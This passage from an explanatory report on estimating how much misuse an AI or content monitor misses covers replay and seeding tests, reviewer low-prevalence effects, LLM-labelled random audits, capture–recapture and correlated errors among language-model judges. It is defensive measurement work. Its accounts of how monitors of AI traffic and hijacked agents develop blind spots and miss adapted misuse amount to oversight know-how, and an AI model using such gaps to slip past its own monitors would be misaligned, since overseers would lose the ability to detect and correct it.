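Faults can also build up slowly. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody changed the models, their input definitions or their thresholds, yet the performance of all four systems drifted from its level in validation.

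| System | AUROC at validation | AUROC after six months in use | Calibration slope at validation | Calibration slope after six months in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis risk | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnostic support for outpatients | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Risk of a bad outcome, from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

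The calibration slope compares predicted risks with what happened. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the predictions are too extreme, with high-scoring patients falling ill less often than predicted and low-scoring patients more often. For the first two systems, calibration worsened within months while AUROC barely moved. An operator who watched only AUROC would have noticed late. Even when AUROC is stable, a shift in scores can change how many patients cross a fixed threshold.

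Kopanitsa links the decline mainly to missing or late data. Over time, more inputs were unavailable when the models ran, including recent vital signs and laboratory results that had not come back yet. Measures of missing and late data explained an additional 21–28% of the variation in calibration, compared with 5–7% for measures of the patient mix. Data problems tended to appear before or alongside the decline.

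These are associations from four systems in one organisation. Kopanitsa acknowledges that treatment prompted by a model can also distort the outcome records used to judge it. But that would not explain the late laboratory results, so at least part of the data problem was real.

The study shows that an operator can't rule out degradation just because a chart has no sudden change. It also supports recording the share of missing fields and the delay in each data feed as an easy precaution. Neither measure requires labels, and both are available as soon as the model runs.

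### Replaying old traffic

In a replay, the operator runs stored traffic with known labels through the current system and compares the new verdicts with the original ones. A frozen model should return the same verdicts, so any difference needs an explanation.

Because both runs use the same cases, a replay can detect fairly small losses. Suppose the monitor originally flagged 300 of 500 stored cases. It now flags 240, having lost 70 and gained 10, so recall has fallen from 60% to 48%. With n for the number of cases, the 95% margin of error for the change is:

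margin = 1.96 × √(lost + gained − (lost − gained)² ÷ n) ÷ n

This gives a loss of 12 percentage points with an interval of about 9 to 15. Two separate samples of 500 cases would have given an interval of about 6 to 18.

The operator should store raw inputs and replay them through every step that live traffic passes through. If a faulty feed strips attachments before messages reach the classifier, a replay that starts at the classifier with intact stored messages will not detect the fault.

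A replay can't show how the monitor handles new behaviour, because the old cases contain none. It also overstates the performance of a monitor whose developers have since retrained it on the stored cases. And it doesn't test the reviewers unless the operator adds old items to their queue without marking them.

### Sending known cases through the live system

Seeding, which puts known cases through the live system, tests the whole path, reviewers included.

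If the monitor catches 60 of 100 seeded cases, the estimate of its recall is 60%, and the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) = 0.096

The interval therefore runs from about 50% to 70%. That is precise enough to detect a fall in recall from 60% to 30%, but not a fall to 55%. With 400 seeded cases the interval would be 55% to 65%, and with 1,000 it would be 57% to 63%. The operator needs nearly 400 cases in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% between two rounds.

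Seeding can also show which stage is failing. Suppose the classifier flags 75 of the 100 seeded cases and reviewers confirm 60 of those. If a later round produces 74 flags but only 45 confirmations, the problem is in the review, not the classifier.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, ran a test of this kind at an American hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists. They gave the images fictitious names and numbers, and revealed that a case was a test only if the radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report. No radiologist reported recognising a test case beforehand.

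The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 44%. Some of the test images were mammograms that an earlier reader had already passed as normal, so this figure doesn't estimate the share of cancers the hospital usually missed. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use the method for routine audits.

Airports already test their screeners in a similar way, using threat image projection, which inserts X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real luggage. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who catch too few. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these threats. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible situation, such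 as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags.

Screeners may catch some of these threats because they look artificial, in which case 88% overstates how well they would find a real weapon. A test of a misuse monitor has the same problem if engineers write plain requests for malware and send them from new accounts. On the imaginary platform where everyone banned returned in disguise, the monitor caught 90% of plain cases but only 33% of all cases. A test that seeded only plain cases would estimate its recall at 90%, and adding more of them would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

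Seeding can also change the performance it measures. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a rare letter, mixed in 50 known targets, and showed the students each known target after they had responded. The students then found more of the real targets. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the improvement was mainly in finding the kind that appeared more often among the known targets. Frequent, visible seeding can therefore raise recall on cases that resemble the seeds but improve it little on other cases.

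Seeded cases used for measurement should be rare compared with real ones, and reviewers should not learn which cases were seeded until the round is over. Evans and colleagues' test cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, a change they judged too small to matter.

### When fewer cases make reviewers worse

A shrinking target population can itself make a monitor worse, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with artificial baggage images. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

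Some misses in such experiments happen because people get used to pressing the "absent" button and press it by mistake. That is unlikely to explain the cancers missed by the radiologists at the American hospital. Nine months after the first test, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session in which half of the images showed cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% in the clinic. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. Evans and colleagues could not match the two settings in every other way, and the radiologists in the laboratory knew that they were in a study. But one might expect them to take more care when they believed the patients were real.

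Similar evidence comes from airport security. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which screeners examined five sets of bags, with weapons common only in the fourth. They were better at finding weapons in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where weapons were rare again. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *You shall not pass* describes the same tendency in checks for fake identity documents. None of these people were content moderators, but they had a similar task, picking out a few real cases from many harmless items.

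Psychologists mostly attribute the low-prevalence effect to a stricter standard of evidence, not to a weaker ability to see the target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe this as a consistent finding in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, whose meta-analysis covers 62 comparisons from 29 publications. As targets become rare, people want more evidence before they report one, so misses rise and false alarms usually fall. Attention may matter too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and attribute most of the misses to lapses in attention.

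People who learn after each decision whether they were right become stricter when targets are rare. Without that feedback, the effect often shrinks or disappears, and in some tasks it reverses, with people broadening their idea of what counts as a target. As real misuse became rarer, reviewers who did this would confirm borderline items, which would keep the hit rate up and hide the decline in misuse.

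Knowing that cases are rare may be enough to make people miss them. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and normal. The students got no feedback in the main part of the experiment but knew what share of the images showed cancer. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. A company that tells its reviewers how well its bans have worked could therefore make them less likely to confirm the cases that remain.

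Majority voting made this worse. If each person is right with probability p, a majority of three independent people is right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is lower than p whenever p is below one half. Adding reviewers therefore helps only when each reviewer would usually get the case right alone. If the company then trains its classifier on the reviewers' labels, the classifier will learn to miss the cases they missed.

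How much this matters to a misuse monitor depends on the classifier's precision, because reviewers see only what it flags. In the earlier example with a million accounts, halving prevalence reduced precision from 55% to 38%, so real cases were still common in the review queue. But if attacks fell from 2% of sessions to 0.1% for the detector of hijacked AI agents described earlier, real attacks would go from one in every 13 flags to one in about 250. If the reviewers' miss rate then rose from 12% to 30%, as in the mammography study, the monitor would find a fifth fewer attacks than it would if only the attack rate had fallen.

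Operators can counter the effect, though few remedies have worked in experiments. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists one research team's attempts, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was giving people short periods of frequent targets with feedback, and it also raised false alarms. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, scattering known targets through the task worked about as well, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. However, the students were looking for a single well-defined letter.

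Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. They kept the share of cancerous cells in the unlabelled images at 20% and varied it in the practice images, which came with correct answers. Labellers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice images showed cancer than when a fifth did. A company could train its reviewers this way, as long as it keeps a separate set of unmarked seeded cases for measuring recall.

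## How can the misuse that the monitor misses be counted?

Seeded cases measure how well a monitor catches misuse that its operator can imitate, but they can't cover methods the operator has never seen. To count the misuse that the monitor misses, the operator has to find some of it in real traffic. The operator can label a random sample, collect cases discovered in other ways, or run a second detector and compare its results with the monitor's.

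### Correcting the monitor's own reading

It would be cheaper to take the monitor's flag rate and correct it for known errors. Epidemiologists do this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which rearranges the identity for the flag rate:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

The formula requires the monitor's recall on the population under study, which an operator doesn't know when the hit rate has fallen. In the earlier example with a million accounts, the monitor flagged about 0.8% of accounts after its hits had halved. If recall is still 60%, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.5%, which is half the original level. If recall has dropped to 30%, it gives 1%, which means prevalence hasn't changed.

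The correction fails completely when a monitor flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model judges each test conversation, and an automatic gate passes or fails it. The researchers compared the gate's verdicts with a full human review of the transcripts. In one batch, the gate caught two of the nine recurring kinds of defect that the reviewers found. Across several batches combined, it caught about 18%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate passed all 100, but the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

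When the flag rate is zero, the formula gives a prevalence of zero or less, whatever the recall. This result can still set an upper limit on prevalence if the operator knows the recall from another source. Finding no flags in 100 conversations would make a prevalence above about 15% unlikely if the recall were 20%, but would set no limit if the recall were 2%.

The number of conversations the gate failed had little to do with the number of defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and the gate failed none of them. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it lowered the "brand voice" score in 113 of the 114 conversations with mishandled confirmations or shopping carts. The gate didn't use those scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule.

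A low reading above zero is only slightly more useful. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if such a gate failed 10% of conversations, the true share with defects could be from 29% to 56%. That range is rough because their recall figure counts kinds of defect, not conversations, and their test conversations had a high proportion of the defects that the gate handles worst.

### Labelling a random sample

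A random audit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the monitor flags. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe one that the image-sharing platform Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It has four steps:

1. Pinterest gives every item that users viewed that day a weight, which is its number of views multiplied by a risk score from the company's safety models. Items without a score get a typical one, and a small constant keeps every weight above zero.
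2. It draws a random sample in which an item's chance of selection, p, is proportional to its weight.
3. A language model labels each sampled item as violating a written policy (1) or not (0).
4. Pinterest divides each item's contribution by p, so that items with a high chance of selection don't dominate the result.

The estimate is then:

prevalence = sum of (views × label ÷ p) ÷ sum of (views ÷ p)

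This measure is a share of views, not items, so a violating image a million people saw counts far more than one nobody saw. The risk score affects how likely Pinterest is to label an item but not which label it gets, so Pinterest can change its enforcement threshold without distorting the measure. Meta also publishes prevalence figures based on views, which are discussed in a later section.

An operator can calculate the monitor's recall by dividing its hit rate by the audited prevalence, as long as both figures count the same thing. If the monitor screens accounts, for example, the audit has to count accounts too.

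### What an audit costs

If every item has the same chance of selection, the number of labels needed is:

labels = 1.96² × (1 − prevalence) ÷ (prevalence × margin²)

To measure a prevalence of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, an operator needs about 96,000 labels. About 96 of those items will be violations, and the number of violations limits the precision. If violations are ten times rarer, the operator needs ten times as many labels for the same relative precision. According to *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), estimating the probability of a 1-in-100,000 event with a relative error of 10% takes about 10 million samples.

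Weighted sampling finds more violations per label, so the platform needs fewer labels. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 items with equal numbers of views, and 1,000 of them are violations. The platform uses a risk score to put 10,000 items in a high-risk group, which contains 950 of the violations. The other 990,000 items contain the remaining 50. The platform labels 5,000 items from each group, so each sampled high-risk item represents two items and each sampled low-risk item represents 198.

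The high-risk sample should contain about 475 violations, each counted as two, which adds 950 to the estimate. The low-risk sample usually contains none, but about one time in five it contains at least one, and each adds 198. The estimate averages 1,000, with a margin of error of about a fifth of that. Uniform sampling would need 96,000 labels to get the same margin, rather than the 10,000 used here.

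Real risk scores are probably less helpful than this one. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting by risk score narrowed the interval by 46%, about as much as labeling three and a half times as many items would. On Pinterest itself, it made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. The company labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each of three policy areas that the paper describes, which is enough to detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% of the average.

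Language models make it affordable to produce this many labels. Pinterest's cost per label is about 95% lower than with human reviewers. Each label takes roughly 3,500 tokens (the units of text that models process), most of them the text of the policy, so 96,000 labels would take about 340 million tokens.

An operator may not need that much precision. In the example with a million accounts, about 2 in every 1,000 unflagged accounts are cases if prevalence has halved, and about 7 in every 1,000 if recall has halved. A sample of 2,000 unflagged accounts would therefore contain about 4 cases or about 14, a difference usually large enough to tell the two explanations apart. If misuse were ten times rarer, the operator would need a sample of 20,000.

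### New misuse with low risk scores

Weighted sampling works less well when bad actors find a trick that keeps their risk scores low. Suppose 1,000 new violations appear on the imaginary platform, all with low scores, doubling the true total to 2,000. The low-risk sample will contain about five violations, each counted as 198. The estimate is still right on average, but its margin of error grows from a fifth to nearly a half. If only 100 new violations appear, the sample will miss all of them about 60% of the time, while a platform that labelled only high-risk items would always miss them.

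Dobi and colleagues simulated a risk score that had become much worse at separating violations from other content. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the interval widened by 63%. The effective sample size, a common diagnostic, hardly changed, so Pinterest also tracks the number of violations in each sample. The simulation made the score less informative about violations in general. A new kind of misuse that always scored close to zero would be harder to find, because each instance would have almost no chance of being sampled.

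Relying too heavily on the score also makes the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised the risk score to the fourth power, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few unlikely selections with very large weights dominated each estimate. An operator worried about new tactics can set aside part of its labelling budget for a uniform sample and pool the results over several weeks.

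### Mistakes in the labels

When violations are rare, even a very accurate labeller can distort the result. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1%, and the labeller catches 90% of violations and wrongly labels 0.1% of innocent items as violations. Measured prevalence is then:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1% × 99.9% = 0.19%

The measured figure is nearly double the true one because there are 999 innocent items for every violation. A labeller that misses a tenth of violations can lower the figure by only a tenth, but false positives can inflate it without limit as violations become rarer.

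These errors can lead to a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the monitor's recall stays at 60% while true prevalence halves to 0.05%. The hit rate also halves, from 0.6 to 0.3 per 1,000, but measured prevalence falls only 24%, to 0.145%. An operator who divides the hit rate by measured prevalence will calculate that recall fell from 32% to 21%, so depletion will look like a failing monitor or adaptation.

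The Rogan–Gladen formula can remove this bias, with the labeller's own error rates in place of the monitor's:

(0.19% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) = 0.1%

But the operator has to know the labeller's false-positive rate very accurately. To measure a rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value, the operator would need about 96,000 more items that experts had confirmed as innocent.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3%) were positive. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the test's false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence can also be negative, for example if an operator measures a prevalence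 of 0.08% and believes the false-positive rate is 0.1%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, name such negative results as one of the method's two main problems. The other is that users often treat the test's error rates as exact.

It is usually cheaper to have experts check everything the labeller calls a violation, which would be about 180 items in a sample of 96,000. This removes the false positives, so the only remaining errors are the violations the labeller missed.

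Before launching a prevalence measure, Pinterest compares the language model's labels with the majority vote of three people. After launch, people check a random part of each day's sample. When measured prevalence moves sharply, Pinterest's experts recheck the positives that affect it most. Pinterest applies the Rogan–Gladen correction only when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence.

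Changing the labelling model can also look like a change in the traffic. In one policy area, Dobi and colleagues found that one model's recall was 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's, while another's was 4 points above. If Pinterest had switched from the first model to the second without adjusting for the difference, measured prevalence would have risen even if the content on the platform had stayed the same.

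No audit can count misuse that the auditor can't recognise. If a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, an auditor who sees one request at a time will label them all as innocent, so the audit should sample whole accounts or long stretches of activity. Each label then takes more work and intrudes more on the user's privacy, and at a prevalence of 0.1%, 99.9% of the accounts that auditors open belong to innocent users.

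### Cases that come to light elsewhere

Cancer screening programmes seldom re-examine a random sample of people with negative results. They count interval cases instead, and combine them with the cases that screening found:

programme sensitivity = screen-detected cases ÷ (screen-detected cases + interval cases)

Goossens, De Brabander and colleagues (2019), in *Flemish breast cancer screening programme*, linked Flemish screening records to the Belgian cancer registry. Of 1,726 cancers diagnosed within two years of a screen in 2014, screening had found 1,123, a programme sensitivity of 65.1%. In Germany, where data protection rules make such links difficult, Heinze, Czwikla and colleagues (2023), in *German mammography screening program*, used insurance claims instead. They counted a cancer as screen-detected if the claims included the case conference that doctors hold after a suspicious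 mammogram. Their sensitivity estimates for 2010 to 2016 ranged from 69.9% to 71.7%.

Small differences in definition change the result, so the gap between the two countries doesn't prove that German screening is better. In Flanders, a cancer counts as screen-detected only if doctors diagnose it within three months of the first follow-up examination. Another German study, cited by Goossens and colleagues, counted any cancer diagnosed within two years of a positive screen as screen-detected. About 58 of the 603 Flemish interval cancers came after a positive screen, so that rule would raise the Flemish figure from 65.1% to 68.4%.

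Programme sensitivity also differs from recall. About 63% of the Flemish interval cancers appeared in the second year after the screen, and some of them may not have been detectable at the time. Counting those cancers as misses underestimates the test's recall, while leaving out missed cancers that haven't yet been diagnosed overestimates it.

The English bowel cancer pilot, like the second Dutch calculation described earlier, compared interval cancers with the number expected without screening:

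recall = 1 − interval cases ÷ expected cases

Weller and colleagues counted 98 interval cancers in the two years after a negative first-round test. At national cancer rates, there would have been 231.5 without screening, which gives a recall of 57.7%. At the rates for the West Midlands, where the pilot took place, there would have been 275.1, which gives a recall of 64.4%. The choice of baseline alone changed the estimate by nearly seven percentage points. Most platforms have no comparable baseline, because they don't know how much misuse would have come to light without the monitor.

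The second OpenAI account of the Tumbler Ridge perpetrator is an online example of an interval case. Each of the main sources reveals a different selection of missed cases.

| Source | Missed cases it tends to reveal | Main reporting bias |
|---|---|---|
| User reports | Content that upsets the people who see it | Many people never report, and people who want the content have no reason to |
| Victims | Fraud, harassment and stolen accounts | Victims may not know which account or service the offender used |
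| Law enforcement | Serious crimes that lead to an investigation | Cases are few and may arrive months or years late |
| Other companies | Bad actors who use several services | The other company's monitor may have the same blind spots |

Dobi and colleagues found that audited prevalence on Pinterest correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Reports are even less useful for AI services, where misuse often has no witnesses.

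Under-reporting makes programme sensitivity look far too high. Suppose a monitor finds 600 of 1,000 cases, and 5% of the 400 missed cases come to light. Programme sensitivity is then 600 ÷ 620, or 97%, when true recall is 60%. The trend can still be informative if reporting habits stay the same:

| What changed | Hits | Interval cases | Programme sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 600 | 20 | 97% |
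| Half of the cases disappear | 300 | 10 | 97% |
| Recall halves | 300 | 35 | 90% |
| Twice as many missed cases come to light | 600 | 40 | 94% |

A rise in interval cases while hits fall is therefore a warning sign of lost recall, and an operator can spot it without labelling any unflagged traffic. But the last row shows that a more visible "report" button or a burst of press coverage could produce a similar rise. Recent months also look better than older ones because their missed cases have had less time to surface, so an operator should compare periods over the same length of follow-up.

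Reviewers can also learn from interval cases what they tend to overlook. Since 2018, the Flemish programme has sent its mammogram readers a yearly list of the cancers they passed as normal. It also sends them a list of their false alarms, so that they don't react to the missed cancers by referring too many women.

### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and later making a second catch. If 60% of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 60% of all the fish. The same method, capture–recapture, can estimate how many cases two detectors both missed:

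total cases = cases found by A × cases found by B ÷ cases found by both

Suppose a monitor finds 600 cases, a second detector finds 400 in the same traffic, and 240 cases are found by both. The estimated total is 600 × 400 ÷ 240 = 1,000. Together the detectors found 760 different cases, so about 240 were missed by both. The monitor found 240 of the second detector's 400 cases, so its estimated recall is 60%.

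When the counts are small, researchers usually use Chapman's version, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses it to estimate how many infections a disease register misses.

*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists four conditions for a sound estimate. The population must be closed, researchers must be able to match cases reliably between the sources, neither source may rely on the other, and every case must have the same chance of appearing in each source. A platform breaks the first condition if it bans the users the monitor catches before the second detector runs. The detectors then share almost no cases, and the estimated total is far too high. The operator can avoid this by running both detectors on the same stored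 traffic.

The other conditions are harder to meet, because a careless bad actor is easy for any detector to catch. The table compares the result when two detectors are independent with the results under two forms of dependence. In the third column, half of the cases are careless and half careful, as in the earlier example, and each detector catches 90% of the careless cases and 20% of the careful ones. In the last column, neither detector can detect 400 of the 1,000 cases, perhaps because they are in a language that neither can process.

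| | Independent detectors | Same cases are easy for both | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Found by the monitor | 600 | 550 | 480 |
| Found by the second detector | 400 | 550 | 300 |
| Found by both | 240 | 425 | 240 |
| Estimated number of cases | 1,000 | 712 | 600 |
| Missed by both, estimated | 240 | 37 | 60 |
| Missed by both, true | 240 | 325 | 460 |

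Dependence of this kind always makes the estimate of missed cases too low. It can also make adaptation look like depletion. If another 200 people learn the trick in the last column, the monitor's hits drop from 480 to 320 and the estimated number of cases drops from 600 to 400, so its estimated recall stays at 80%. The operator would conclude that a third of the bad actors had left, when all 1,000 were still there.

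According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, checking whether two sources depend on each other requires at least a third source. Even then, the check may not reveal a type of case that all the sources miss.

### Are two AI detectors independent?

A second detector bought from another company may not give an independent opinion. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how often language models make the same mistakes when they judge which of two answers is better. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

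*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models make more similar errors. It also found that errors were more similar between models from the same developer, while Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those from one company. Neither result comes from misuse detection, but both give reason to doubt that models from different suppliers make independent errors.

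Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between the errors of leading models and those of smaller, openly available ones, with an average correlation of 0.07. A weaker detector that works differently may therefore suit capture–recapture better than a stronger one that resembles the monitor. A detector based on payment records or account links could be even more independent, since it doesn't read the text.

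Agreement between detectors can't show that they have caught all the misuse. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that models that consistently make the same error never contradict one another, so a check for contradictions won't find it.

A test on AI agents shows that the method can work well but can also fail without warning. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, replayed agents' recorded sessions through a system whose logging components repeatedly broke down. The method estimated the total number of actions by comparing two activity logs with a record of the system's final state. Its 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if runs excluded for technical problems count as failures. Without the final-state record, the method relied on two logs that had lost entries during the same breakdowns,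 and its interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs slightly more likely to lose actions that the final-state record couldn't show. When those losses were a fifth more common, the interval contained the true value only 19% of the time, yet it was barely wider than before. An analyst could not have detected the problem from the result. Theodoro therefore recommends checking how the logs work before trusting the estimate.

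### Two detectors in two populations

Capture–recapture as described here needs reviewers to confirm each case. Hui and Walter introduced a method that needs no confirmed labels, only the flags from two detectors in two populations. Veterinary researchers use it for diseases that have no perfect test, such as foot-and-mouth disease in cattle. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* lists its conditions: prevalence must differ between the populations, each test must perform equally well in both, and the tests must be independent given the animal's true status.

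For a prevalence π, recalls R₁ and R₂, and false-positive rates F₁ and F₂, the share of accounts that both detectors flag is:

both flag = π × R₁ × R₂ + (1 − π) × F₁ × F₂

Similar equations give the shares that only one detector flags and that neither flags. The table shows the counts for two groups of 100,000 accounts, calculated from invented rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flag | 1,519 | 320 |
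| Only the monitor flags | 2,431 | 1,270 |
| Only the second detector flags | 2,881 | 2,160 |
| Neither flags | 93,169 | 96,250 |

Each group supplies three independent numbers, because the fourth follows from the total. That makes six numbers for six unknowns: two recalls, two false-positive rates and two prevalences. If both detectors do better than chance, only one set of values fits. The monitor has a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and the second detector has 50% and 2%. Prevalence is 5% in group A and 1% in group B.

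The method needs a lot of traffic but no human labels. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* calculates that 50,000 samples from cattle would be enough to measure a recall of 70% to within about five percentage points. Many platforms could run two detectors on far more accounts than that.

Choosing the two populations is harder. Accounts that the monitor has never screened and accounts that it has screened many times differ in the prevalence of misuse, as the method requires. But the misuse left among the repeatedly screened accounts is harder to detect, because accounts with easily detected misuse are more likely to have been removed. Recall therefore differs between the two populations too, and the estimates will be wrong.

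This method also fails to count misuse that neither detector can pick up. Both detectors flag such cases no more often than innocent accounts, so the calculation treats them as innocent. Weaker dependence between detectors also makes the estimates less reliable. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) simulated five medical tests, four of which tended to miss the same infected people. When the model wrongly assumed independence, its 95% interval for the fifth test's specificity (the share of uninfected people who test negative) contained the true value in only 8% of simulations, compared with 97% for a model that allowed for the dependence.

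An analyst with five tests has enough data to estimate such dependence. Two detectors and two populations provide only six numbers, all of which are needed to estimate the existing unknowns, so adding another unknown leaves no unique answer.

### Using the audit as the second detector

A random audit can serve as a second detector that is independent by design, because chance alone decides which accounts it includes. Epidemiologists call this an anchor stream. The first detector can then be as unrepresentative as it likes, according to *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025). *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) gives the formula, which for a monitor amounts to:

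total cases = cases found by the monitor + cases found only by the audit ÷ share of accounts audited

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are cases of misuse. The monitor finds 600 of them, and an audit of a random tenth of accounts finds 40 that the monitor missed. The estimated total is 600 + 40 ÷ 0.1 = 1,000, with a margin of error of about 12%. An estimate from the audit alone would have a margin of about 19%, because it would also have sampling error for the 600 cases that the monitor has already counted. The combined estimate puts the monitor's recall between about 54% and 68%.

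Labelling mistakes still matter. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) accounts for them by combining the method with the Rogan–Gladen correction. In the example, a labeller with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly add about 100 accounts to the 40 real cases. Because each account counts as ten, these errors would double the estimated total to 2,000. To prevent that, experts would have to check all of the roughly 140 accounts labelled as misuse.

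## What does a group left without the intervention reveal?

A random audit can show that misuse has become rarer since a monitor's launch, but not whether it would have become rarer anyway. To find that out, an operator needs a comparison group the intervention did not reach. Medical researchers have made such comparisons on a large scale, for example with tuberculosis, an infectious disease that people can have and spread without noticing symptoms.

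### A trial of tuberculosis screening in Vietnam

The ACT3 trial covered 120 small communities in Ca Mau Province, Vietnam. Researchers chose 60 of them at random for tuberculosis screening. Once a year for three years, starting in 2014, health workers went door to door in those communities and asked everyone aged 15 or over, with or without symptoms, for a sputum sample. They tested the samples with Xpert, a rapid genetic test for the tuberculosis bacterium, and offered treatment to people who had the disease. In the other 60 communities, doctors diagnosed people who came to a clinic, as usual. In the fourth year, the researchers surveyed both groups.

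The table shows the results reported in *Scoping review of community-wide screening to break the chain of TB transmission* (Horsburgh, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026).

| Cases per 100,000 people | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened communities | 389 | 308 | 176 | 126 |
| Unscreened communities | – | – | – | 226 |

In the fourth year, prevalence in the communities randomised to screening was 44% lower than in the unscreened ones (ratio 0.56, 95% interval 0.40 to 0.78). An official who had figures only for the screened communities would see a fall of 68% and might overestimate the effect of screening by crediting it with the whole fall.

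Communities were randomly assigned to screening, so both groups probably started with similar prevalence, although nobody measured it in the unscreened group. If both started at 389 per 100,000, prevalence fell by 163 per 100,000 without screening, and screening lowered it by another 100. About 60% of the fall in the screened communities would have happened anyway.

That calculation is sound only if the yearly rounds and the final survey measured the same thing. Both tested adults with Xpert regardless of symptoms. The first round and the survey of the unscreened communities were also both first screens, so a cleared backlog can't explain why the first round found 389 cases and the survey found 226. However, health workers followed up positive results in the yearly rounds with X-rays and cultures, while the survey counted anyone with one positive sample. If the yearly figures include only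 confirmed cases, the true fall was steeper than calculated.

The 42% fall in three years without screening is still surprisingly large, given that Horsburgh and colleagues put the worldwide decline in prevalence at less than 1% a year. They suggest that other factors were at work, that the benefits of screening spilled over into the unscreened communities, or both. If there was spillover, the trial would understate the effect of screening, because the comparison group benefited too.

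A study in Dongchuan, China, which Horsburgh and colleagues also review, reports prevalence for both groups at both times. It fell from 83.8 to 35.4 per 100,000 in communities with screening and from 78.8 to 63.7 in those without. The drop in the screened communities was 58%, but allowing for the decline in the other communities lowers the estimated effect of screening to 48%. The screened communities had only about 34,000 residents, so their rates represent about 29 cases at the start and 12 at the end.

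### Errors that even a randomised trial can contain

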